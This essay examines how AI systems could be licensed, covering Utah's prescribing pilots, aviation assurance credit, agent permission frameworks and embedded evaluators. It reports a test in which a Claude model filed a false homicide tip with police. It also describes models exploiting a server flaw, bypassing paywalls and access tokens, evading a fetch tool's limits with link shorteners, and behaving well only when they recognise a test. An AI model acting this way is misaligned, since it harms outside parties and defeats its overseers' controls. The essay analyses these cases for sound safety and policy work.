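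Shadow trials are less informative about a system that carries out a long plan. If the stock drone shadows a human dispatcher, it might choose at nine o'clock to send three units of blood to one clinic while the dispatcher sends them to another. The clinics' stocks then depend on the dispatcher's choice, so the trial can't show how the drone would have handled the results of its own. If the two agree on 90% of decisions and make ten a day, the drone's plan is tested for a full day on only about 35% of days. When they disagree, someone still has to work out which was right, and the trial doesn't reveal mistakes they share.

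### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone beyond shadow trials and lets AI systems prescribe. On 5 October 2026, a pilot began in which software from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the software can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

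Suppose the physician never finds anything wrong. The rule of three then gives these limits on the software's failure rate. The last row assumes a sample of 20 patients a week for a year:

| Point reached | Patients checked | 95% upper limit on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Physician stops approving in advance | 100 | 3% |
| Physician stops reviewing every decision | 500 | 0.6% |
| One year of weekly samples | 1,540 | 0.2% |

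When the physician stops approving prescriptions in advance, the software could still be getting 3% of them wrong, which would mean errors for 12 of the next 400 patients. A rate of 0.6% would mean 60 failures among 10,000 patients. A single failure would raise the 3% and 0.6% limits to about 4.7% and 0.95%. These figures assume that the physician notices every error, but the radiologists who saw wrong suggestions from a supposed AI system often went along with them. If the physician notices only half the errors, the limits double.

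Whether an error rate of 0.6% is good enough depends on the type of error. The wrong cream might irritate someone's skin for a week. Isotretinoin, an oral drug for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects, so a similar error rate with it would be alarming. The pilot allows only topical treatments, so the software can't prescribe isotretinoin. That restriction probably protects patients more than the 500 reviews do.

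The reviews would miss several kinds of harm. If one patient in 10,000 has a severe allergic reaction, there is a 95% chance that none of the first 500 will. Harm can also fall mostly on a small group, such as pregnant patients, for whom doctors generally avoid some topical acne drugs. If five of the 500 patients are pregnant and the software treats all five correctly, its failure rate for pregnant patients could still be as high as 45%.

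Other harms appear too late for an early review to catch. Acne treatments often need weeks or months to work, so a physician who reviews a decision after a few days can judge only whether it seemed reasonable. By the time it is clear that a patient needed something stronger, the patient may have scars. Reviewing patients individually would also miss antibiotic resistance, because each prescription for an antibiotic cream may be defensible even though thousands of them together encourage resistant bacteria.

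The Utah numbers understate Nolla's experience. Athletech News reports that the company treated more than 50,000 patients in Norway in six months. If none of them had come to serious harm, the upper limit on the rate of serious harm would be about one in 17,000, which is much better evidence about rare reactions than the Utah numbers provide. But the number of patients treated doesn't show how many were followed up and found unharmed. Utah would also need to know how many of the Norwegian prescriptions a doctor had checked first.

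### Is renewing a prescription paperwork?

Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic led to a dispute about what the software's task was. Since January 2026, Doctronic's software has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then check a random sample of about 10%. If all 250 are correct, the upper limit on the failure rate for that class is 1.2%.

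The state regards this work as largely administrative. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes "routine, guideline-based prescription renewals" as slowing down clinics. The state's medical licensing board disagrees, and on 20 April it strongly recommended suspending the pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. In its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that for every refill a doctor must assess the patient afresh, adjusting the dose, looking for side effects and new drug interactions, and making sure the drug still works. Without this assessment, it warned, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

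If the board is right, all 250 checks could find no errors and still miss the main harm. A reviewer might confirm that a renewal matches the original prescription and the guidelines without learning that the patient would have done better on a newer drug. Doctronic's evidence has a similar weakness. Deseret News (2026) gives the company's figure that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. At 1,000 renewals a week, that leaves ten disagreements, and the figure doesn't show whether they involve a slightly different dose or a dangerous drug.

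The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the software must automatically pass a case to a physician in certain situations, for example when it involves conflicting information, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for a human review. Junior doctors have much the same duty to call for help. This protects patients only if the software identifies the cases it can't handle, so reviewers should concentrate on the cases it did not pass on. If reviewers sample 10% of these cases and the software wrongly keeps one dangerous case a week, there is about a 35% chance that they will see none of the dangerous cases in ten weeks.

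The department also wrote that it evaluates whether a company can use AI "safely enough to merit temporary regulatory relief". This differs from certification, because a medical licence records that a doctor has met the profession's requirements, while Utah is temporarily lifting some of those requirements, for 12 months in Doctronic's case, to see how the software performs. The board complained that nobody had consulted it. Doctors have an interest in who may prescribe, but the board also has the most experience in deciding when someone is ready to prescribe alone, and it would be strange to design a licence for software without it. The Nolla pilot began less than six months after the letter.

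Both pilots loosen supervision while the task stays the same. Junior doctors also move on to harder work, and that progression is the most difficult part of the human system to copy. Even a perfect record with acne creams would be little evidence of whether the software should prescribe isotretinoin.

### How far the comparison with people holds

A driving test covers a tiny share of what a driver will encounter, but it is useful because skills tend to go together in people. Someone who judges gaps well at a junction can probably judge them at a roundabout, even if the test route didn't include one. Authorities also have records of millions of licensed drivers, so they can check what passing the test predicts.

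Passing a test predicts much less for AI systems. OpenAI's agents were far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to serve models, so an examiner who had seen only the first kind of task would have greatly overestimated their ability at the second. A language model may also pass a written medical examination partly because similar questions were in its training data. An authority could in principle find out what an examination predicts by testing many models and following their records in service, but there are only a few leading models at any time, and their developers replace them within months.

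Common sense is less of a problem than it was when Cummings wrote. Today's language models can explain why nobody should mix bleach with an acid descaler, without being given a rule about it. The remaining difficulty is that examiners have little idea where to look for a model's mistakes. They know how people go wrong, and they watch whether a learner driver checks the mirrors because learners forget to. But a model may do work that few people could do and then make a mistake that no person would make.

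Most doctors are more careful because they can lose their licence for careless prescribing. This sanction doesn't carry over to a model, which has no career to protect. Its supplier does have something to lose, and an authority can withdraw permission from every copy of a model in a day, much faster than it could discipline the same number of doctors. This gives the supplier a reason to fix the model but doesn't affect the model as it makes decisions. Withdrawing permission would also cut off every patient who relied on the service, which might make the authority reluctant to act.

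People behave better with an examiner in the car, but after the test, the police, insurance premiums and the fear of a crash keep most of them reasonably careful. None of these pressures will keep a model careful in service if it behaves well only when it recognises a test.

Licensing also relies on people to know when they are unfit to work. A pilot with a bad cold is supposed to stay on the ground. In the 2018 paper *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose a similar check for machines. The system would carry a description of its own parts and another of the limits within which the authority approved it, and would keep comparing both with what is happening. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only ten, the system could treat it as faulty, rely on other sensors and tell the operator. They acknowledge that it is harder to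 catch a sensor that reports on time but gives wrong readings. The system also could not approve itself for new conditions, and it could detect that it was leaving the approved ones only if someone had described the relevant limit.

An examiner can test a model far more thoroughly than a human candidate, by running many copies for as long as necessary and repeating any case exactly. Suppose a team takes 1,000 acne patients' records and makes 20 versions of each, changing one detail at a time. If each of the 20,000 cases takes a minute, 100 copies of the model can finish them in three hours and 20 minutes. A human candidate would soon recognise the repeated patients and would be exhausted long before the end.

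The team also needs fewer correct answers to make these comparisons. A doctor doesn't have to decide which cream is best to know that changing the patient's name should make no difference and that adding a pregnancy might. The team can find many errors by looking for prescriptions that change when they shouldn't or don't change when they should. But it can't treat the 20,000 cases as independent, because they come from 1,000 people.

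To repeat a test exactly, the examiner needs the same version of the model, the same input, and control over any random choices the software makes. If a company rents its model from a supplier, the old version may no longer be available. If the agent uses live websites, someone must have recorded what they showed during the original test.

An authority that borrows from human licensing should keep the stages but replace the short examination with a very long one. It should license one version of the software for a list of tasks, and require more evidence to add a task than to reduce supervision of one already on the list.

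### Credit for preventing accidents

Producing so much evidence is expensive. If the cost keeps useful equipment out of aircraft, people may die in accidents that the equipment would have prevented. EASA's *Net Safety Benefit* memorandum (2021) addresses this problem for small aircraft. Certification had traditionally examined what happens when equipment fails, and generally gave no credit for accidents that the equipment prevents. The memorandum allows EASA to lower the required assurance level by one if the equipment clearly makes flying safer. For airborne software, going from Level B to Level C removes few objectives but most of the independent checks.

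The 2021 policy has narrow limits:

- It applies only to certain single-engine aeroplanes and small helicopters.
- The equipment must address a safety concern that EASA's annual review or the European safety plan has identified.
- The change must not let the aircraft do anything new, such as fly by instruments when it previously could not.
- EASA will not accept Level D for a failure that could be catastrophic.

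The policy doesn't change the severity of each failure or its permitted probability. A special board decides each case, because EASA found these assessments "somewhat subjective". The 2026 draft would allow a similar one-level reduction for AI systems, and mefby adds that it sets a minimum level.

A simple calculation illustrates the case for the policy. Suppose loss of control causes 20 fatal accidents a year in a fleet of small aircraft, and a new stabilising system prevents 30% of them in the aircraft that carry it. A Level C version cheap enough for every owner to install would prevent six accidents a year. A Level B version so expensive that only a fifth of owners bought it would prevent 1.2. The fleet would be safer with the cheaper version as long as that version caused fewer than 4.8 more accidents a year than the expensive one.

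It is hard to establish that the number of accidents is one a year and not five, partly because the policy removes assurance work that would have helped to support that estimate. Engineers have decades of experience with what Level C delivers for conventional software, so an error that large seems unlikely there. They have little such experience with learned systems, so a developer's estimate of the harm could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

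The estimate of the benefit is uncertain too. Even without the system, about one year in ten would have 14 or fewer accidents by chance, so a fall from 20 to 14 in the first year would be weak evidence that the system helped. Owners who trust the system might also fly in worse weather. The 2021 policy rules out new equipment that extends what the aircraft may officially do, but it can't stop owners from doing this.

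In its paper for the aviation directors' conference, EASA wrote that some AI applications bring a "demonstrable safety benefit" and that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". These statements are consistent if the expectation concerns the number of accidents and not the amount of paperwork for each component. In that case, an applicant should have to demonstrate the benefit before getting a reduction in paperwork. The memorandum also warns against counting the same credit twice, since a lower assurance level may also let the applicant use an easier method of showing compliance.

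The strongest candidates for this credit are systems that act only when the alternative is almost certain death. If the only pilot is unconscious, an AI system that lands safely nine times in ten is an enormous improvement. The main danger is that it might take over from a healthy pilot, and a conventional monitor could guard against much of this. A planner that manages every flight would have to improve on competent pilots, who very rarely crash, and its mistakes could kill people who would otherwise have arrived safely. EASA should refuse the reduction for such a planner until the benefit shows up in accident records.

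## Software agents: certifying permissions when no purpose is fixed

Utah could loosen its supervision of Nolla's acne software in stages because the software had one narrow task. A software agent, a goal-directed program that acts through digital tools, often has no fixed task. The same agent may book a flight, repair a database and answer a landlord's letter. Usually no authority examines it before sale, and an examiner would struggle to decide what to test.

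There is no standard definition of an AI agent, according to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026). OpenAI describes agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic describes them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. A fixed script that files tax returns might meet OpenAI's description but not Anthropic's.

### Rules without an examination

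The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the EU's Act has no separate category for agents, but that its definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover them. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities therefore apply to agents. Since August 2026, transparency rules have also applied to agents meant to interact with people or generate content. Stricter duties will apply only to agents that qualify as high-risk, which depends largely on their intended purpose. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also count towards classifying it as posing systemic risk, which gives its provider further duties.

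The Commission calls these views preliminary and has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security. For now, an agent that can delete all of a company's files needs no assessment under the Act before sale unless its purpose is high-risk.

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes standards and guidance but does not approve products, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* divides the work into industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST also asked for comments on agent security and on how agents should identify themselves and obtain authorisation.

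Identity has since been a main theme. When an agent asks a bank for someone's records, the bank can't enforce any limit on the agent unless it knows which agent is asking, whom the agent acts for and what that person has allowed. In August, NIST's Bill Fisher (2026) argued for a strong identity foundation in *Back to the Future*. In October, Booth (2026) set out principles for the systems that would manage these identities in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

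That month NIST also published, with NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, notifying the government, and checking containment before an agent resumes work. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit" policies or controls. Including implicit policies is sensible because operators leave so much unsaid. But a company could follow all ten practices without anyone having determined that its agent is safe to use.

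### The form that nobody mentioned

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was in an automated test. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, though the site gave no description. The model left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

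The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police still criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report also describes Claude models running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, working around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link shorteners to get past a web-fetching tool's limits. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude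 Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Bot Mutiny also quotes the report on the model's instructions, which banned logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and making any destructive submission, but "did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden actions allows anything its author forgets to include. The ban on destructive submissions might have covered the tip, but only if the model recognised that a false witness statement can do damage without deleting anything.

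A list of permitted actions reverses the default, so that anything not listed is blocked. If the test had allowed the model only to open pages, follow links and scroll, and separate software had blocked everything else, the model could not have submitted the tip, however it interpreted the page. Anthropic would not have needed to anticipate police tip lines.

Blocking forms also blocks much of the useful web. A search box is a form, and so is the page where a tenant reports a broken boiler. Suppose 1,000 random pages lead to 1,000 tasks, of which 300 need a search box, 95 need to send a harmless message and five would send something like the false tip. Blocking every form prevents the five bad submissions but also 395 good tasks. Allowing search boxes restores 300 of those, but the list still blocks 19 harmless messages for each bad one.

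This restriction matters little in a test, because engineers can practise the other submissions on copies of websites. But it makes the agent useless to a tenant who wants it to report a faulty boiler. The agent could fill in the form and leave the tenant to press the button. That would work well for one boiler but badly for a clerk with 200 forms a day, given how few testers refused a dangerous command after many requests. The agent could also be allowed to submit forms only on named sites, such as the landlord's. It would then keep most of its usefulness for a business with a few regular suppliers, but not for someone who wants help with whatever comes up.

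The link-shortening cases show that software enforcing a list of permitted addresses has to check where a request ends up, not only the address the agent requests. A shortener gives a web page a second address, so an agent might otherwise reach a blocked page through a permitted shortener.

### Approving a combination

The main alternative to certifying a model for a purpose is to certify a particular combination of model, tools, permissions and safeguards. The consultant Markus Brinsa argues for this in *Safe, as They See It* (2026). A model that drafts emails for review poses very different risks from the same model with permission to send them, open attachments and carry out instructions on other systems, so one approval shouldn't cover both.

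Imagine a housing association that uses an agent to arrange repairs. A certificate might describe the following combination:

| Part | What the certificate covers | Change that would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One version of a language model | The supplier replaces it |
| Tools | The repairs mailbox and the contractors' calendar | Someone connects the payment system |
| Permissions | Read requests, and book listed contractors for up to £300 a job and 20 jobs a day | The limit rises to £3,000 |
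| Safeguards | Software that blocks unlisted actions, and a record of every booking | Someone turns the blocking off for a busy week |

An assessor can work out some of the worst cases from this table without predicting what the model will do. The agent can't commit more than 20 × £300 = £6,000 a day, even if it books plumbers at random. This limit holds only if the blocking software works, and that software is simple enough to test by conventional methods.

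Permissions don't prevent harm from what the agent fails to do. It could leave an elderly tenant without heating for a week while waiting for the cheapest contractor, and still keep every booking within its limits. The association would need separate evidence that the agent recognises urgent requests. An assessor can at least test for this, because the tools and permissions have narrowed the agent's work to repairs.

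The assessor must also check that an agent's actual permissions match the documented ones. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Brinsa, the models were told they had no internet access, but a partner had misconfigured the test environment and given it to them. Anyone who approved those tests from the documents alone would have wrongly concluded that the agents were contained. Anthropic later discovered a fourth incident and conceded that its auditing before release "did not warn us". Testing a model is therefore a poor substitute for trying to breach the restrictions around it.

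### How much freedom to allow

A certificate also has to fix how closely people will supervise the agent. The best-known scale for agents comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, in which Feng, McDonald and Zhang grade agents by the user's role. An agent that rebooks stranded airline passengers might work at any of their five levels:

| Level | User's role | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
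| 1 | Operator | Directs the agent and decides each step |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and rebooks alongside the agent, and either can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Answers the agent's questions about preferences while it does most of the work |
| 4 | Approver | Decides only specified high-stakes cases, such as fares above £1,000 |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can shut the agent down in an emergency |

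Feng, McDonald and Zhang also propose autonomy certificates, which would set the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its capabilities and surroundings. An airline could refuse any agent with a certificate above Level 4, and agents from different companies could check one another's certificates before working together.

The level alone would be a weak basis for approval, because an agent that sorts holiday photographs and one that pays invoices could both be Level 5. Level 4 also works only if someone has correctly specified which cases need approval. If Anthropic's test had required approval for the actions on its forbidden list instead of banning them, the model would still have submitted the tip without asking.

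Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, object that the scale doesn't help anyone assess what an agent can do or how serious its mistakes would be. Their framework, developed for ExxonMobil, grades capability from C1 to C5 and permission from A1 to A5. The assessor first grades the agent's capability, which limits how much autonomy the company may consider. The company then allows a level only if it finds the risk acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, where people call on the agent for single tasks, the agent needs a redesign. Companies treat staff similarly, since an accountant who is able to approve a large payment may still need a second signature.

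The important boundary is between A3 and A4. At A3 the agent carries out multi-step tasks under supervision, and each action must be approved, reversible or otherwise limited in the harm it can do. At A4 people set the goal and the limits in advance and don't approve individual steps. An advanced coding agent has capability C4, but a company could hold it at A3 and still let it save changes to a code repository, because a colleague can undo them. The same permission would not suit an agent that sends commands to a chemical process.

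Anthropic's test gave the model a goal and some limits and then left it alone, which amounts to A4. Zheng and colleagues expect failures at that level to come more often from the design or specification than from mistakes in execution. The police tip fits this, since the model filled in the form competently but the specification was incomplete. At A3 the submission would have needed approval or some other safeguard, because nobody can take back a tip that a detective has read.

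Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to stay between A1 and A3. But their process leaves the company to decide the hardest question, whether the risk is acceptable, using its own questionnaires. This is reasonable when the company bears most of the harm, but less so when the harm falls on outsiders, such as a police department that never agreed to take part in a test.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), from the Responsible AI Institute, scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its authority to act, how many people a failure would affect and whether anyone can reverse its actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the top risk tier. An agent that scores 3 on reversibility and 1 on the other eleven dimensions would look harmless if judged only by its average, which is about 1.17. The top tier calls for stronger controls, such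 as third-party validation, and users should reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or setting change.

The rule may be too coarse to guide an assessor, though. Access to third-party systems also scores 3, so an agent that only reads public websites could be placed in the same tier as one that transfers money. If nearly every useful agent is in the top tier, the tier won't help an authority decide where to send its few assessors.

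### A certificate and the tests behind it

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a certificate that combines permissions with tests. It applies to one version of an agent and to an operational envelope with five parts: the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the conditions that must always hold, the regulations it must follow, and its level of autonomy. For example, an agent that watches for money laundering may flag a transaction, file two kinds of official report or pass the case to a person. It may not approve loans or make trades, and it must never tell customers that it has reported them. A run complies only if every step stays inside the envelope, so one unlisted action is a violation even if it does no harm.

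The tests come from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts and rules. For each regulation, software generates at least one case where the agent should apply the rule and one where it should detect a violation. If a rule has a threshold, such as the $10,000 at which American banks must report cash transactions, the software adds cases just above and below it. Other tests check whether the agent can be tricked into ignoring its instructions, leaking data or exceeding its role. The result is a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected.

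Tuan and Sanyal tried the method in financial technology, banking, insurance and healthcare, with rules from the United States and Vietnam. They generated 1,800 scenarios and compared them with 125 regulatory requirements. Scenarios from the ontology covered 48.3% of the requirements, while a common method that invents different kinds of user covered 33.1%. The ontology's advantage over simply asking a language model for test cases was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

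These percentages measure how much of the requirements the tests cover, not how safe any agent is. An agent could pass every scenario from the better method without being tested on more than half of the requirements, so passing would not yet justify calling it "approved". A language model also judged which requirements each scenario covered, and Tuan and Sanyal leave checking its judgements against people's to future work.

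A trial at a Vietnamese bank is better evidence for the approach. The bank ran a screening agent in shadow mode. The agent handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. Simulated cases then showed that the cause was a setting that removed the accent marks from Vietnamese names. The fault was in the configuration around the model, so certifying the model alone would not have caught it. Under Vietnamese law, the bank, not the vendor, would have been liable for the missed matches.

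### Who could refuse approval?

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a certification process that keeps pace with the technology, and Brinsa asks who would decide which reading of the evidence counts. Private companies already certify agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, for example, links its AIUC-1 standard to insurance. A private certifier can examine an applicant's actual tools and permissions, but it sees only what the applicant shows it, and the applicant usually pays for the certification.

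Some AI developers have instead let outside assessors work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require some redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

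Those redactions soon limited what METR could publish in its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions had happened. Readers therefore learn METR's conclusions but can't check most of the reasons for them. The same is true of much of an aviation authority's work, but the authority, unlike METR, can act on what it has seen.

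OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

| Assessor | Access | Independence | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private certifier | What the applicant provides, including its tools and permissions | The applicant usually pays | Can withhold the certificate, but not stop the sale |
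| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | No company veto, but some redactions | None over a release |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within an agreed scope | Publish independently, with redactions and possible delays | None over a release |

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't one, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. That comparison overstates the evaluators' power, because a bank can't make its supervisors leave.

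Gyges is right about authority, but an assessor without it can still be useful. Cruise's regulators acted within weeks once they had information the company hadn't selected, and an embedded team could supply such information if a regulator existed to receive it. But when access depends on a company's consent, the company can withhold it. Brinsa cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic released one model in September without first giving the UK AI Security Institute access, which it had never done with its earlier frontier releases. Anthropic hasn't explained why.

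The embedded teams also lack information about each customer's setup. METR can study how a model behaves inside Anthropic, but it wouldn't know that a housing association had just connected the model to its payment system. The association's certifier would know about the payment system but probably very little about the model's training. A workable scheme would need embedded assessors to report on each model version and someone closer to the customer to examine the tools, permissions and safeguards.

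For some customers, the second assessor could be a regulator that already has the power to refuse. Tuan and Sanyal note that Vietnam's AI law treats AI in financial services as high-risk, with compliance due in September 2027. A banking regulator could demand a certificate for an agent that screens customers, because the bank has given the agent a definite job and the regulator can stop the bank from using it. American banking guidance doesn't yet go this far. Liu and colleagues point out that the federal guidance on managing model risk expressly excludes generative and agentic AI.

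No regulator has similar control over a general-purpose assistant on a private laptop. The owner decides what the assistant may do and can widen its permissions with a click.
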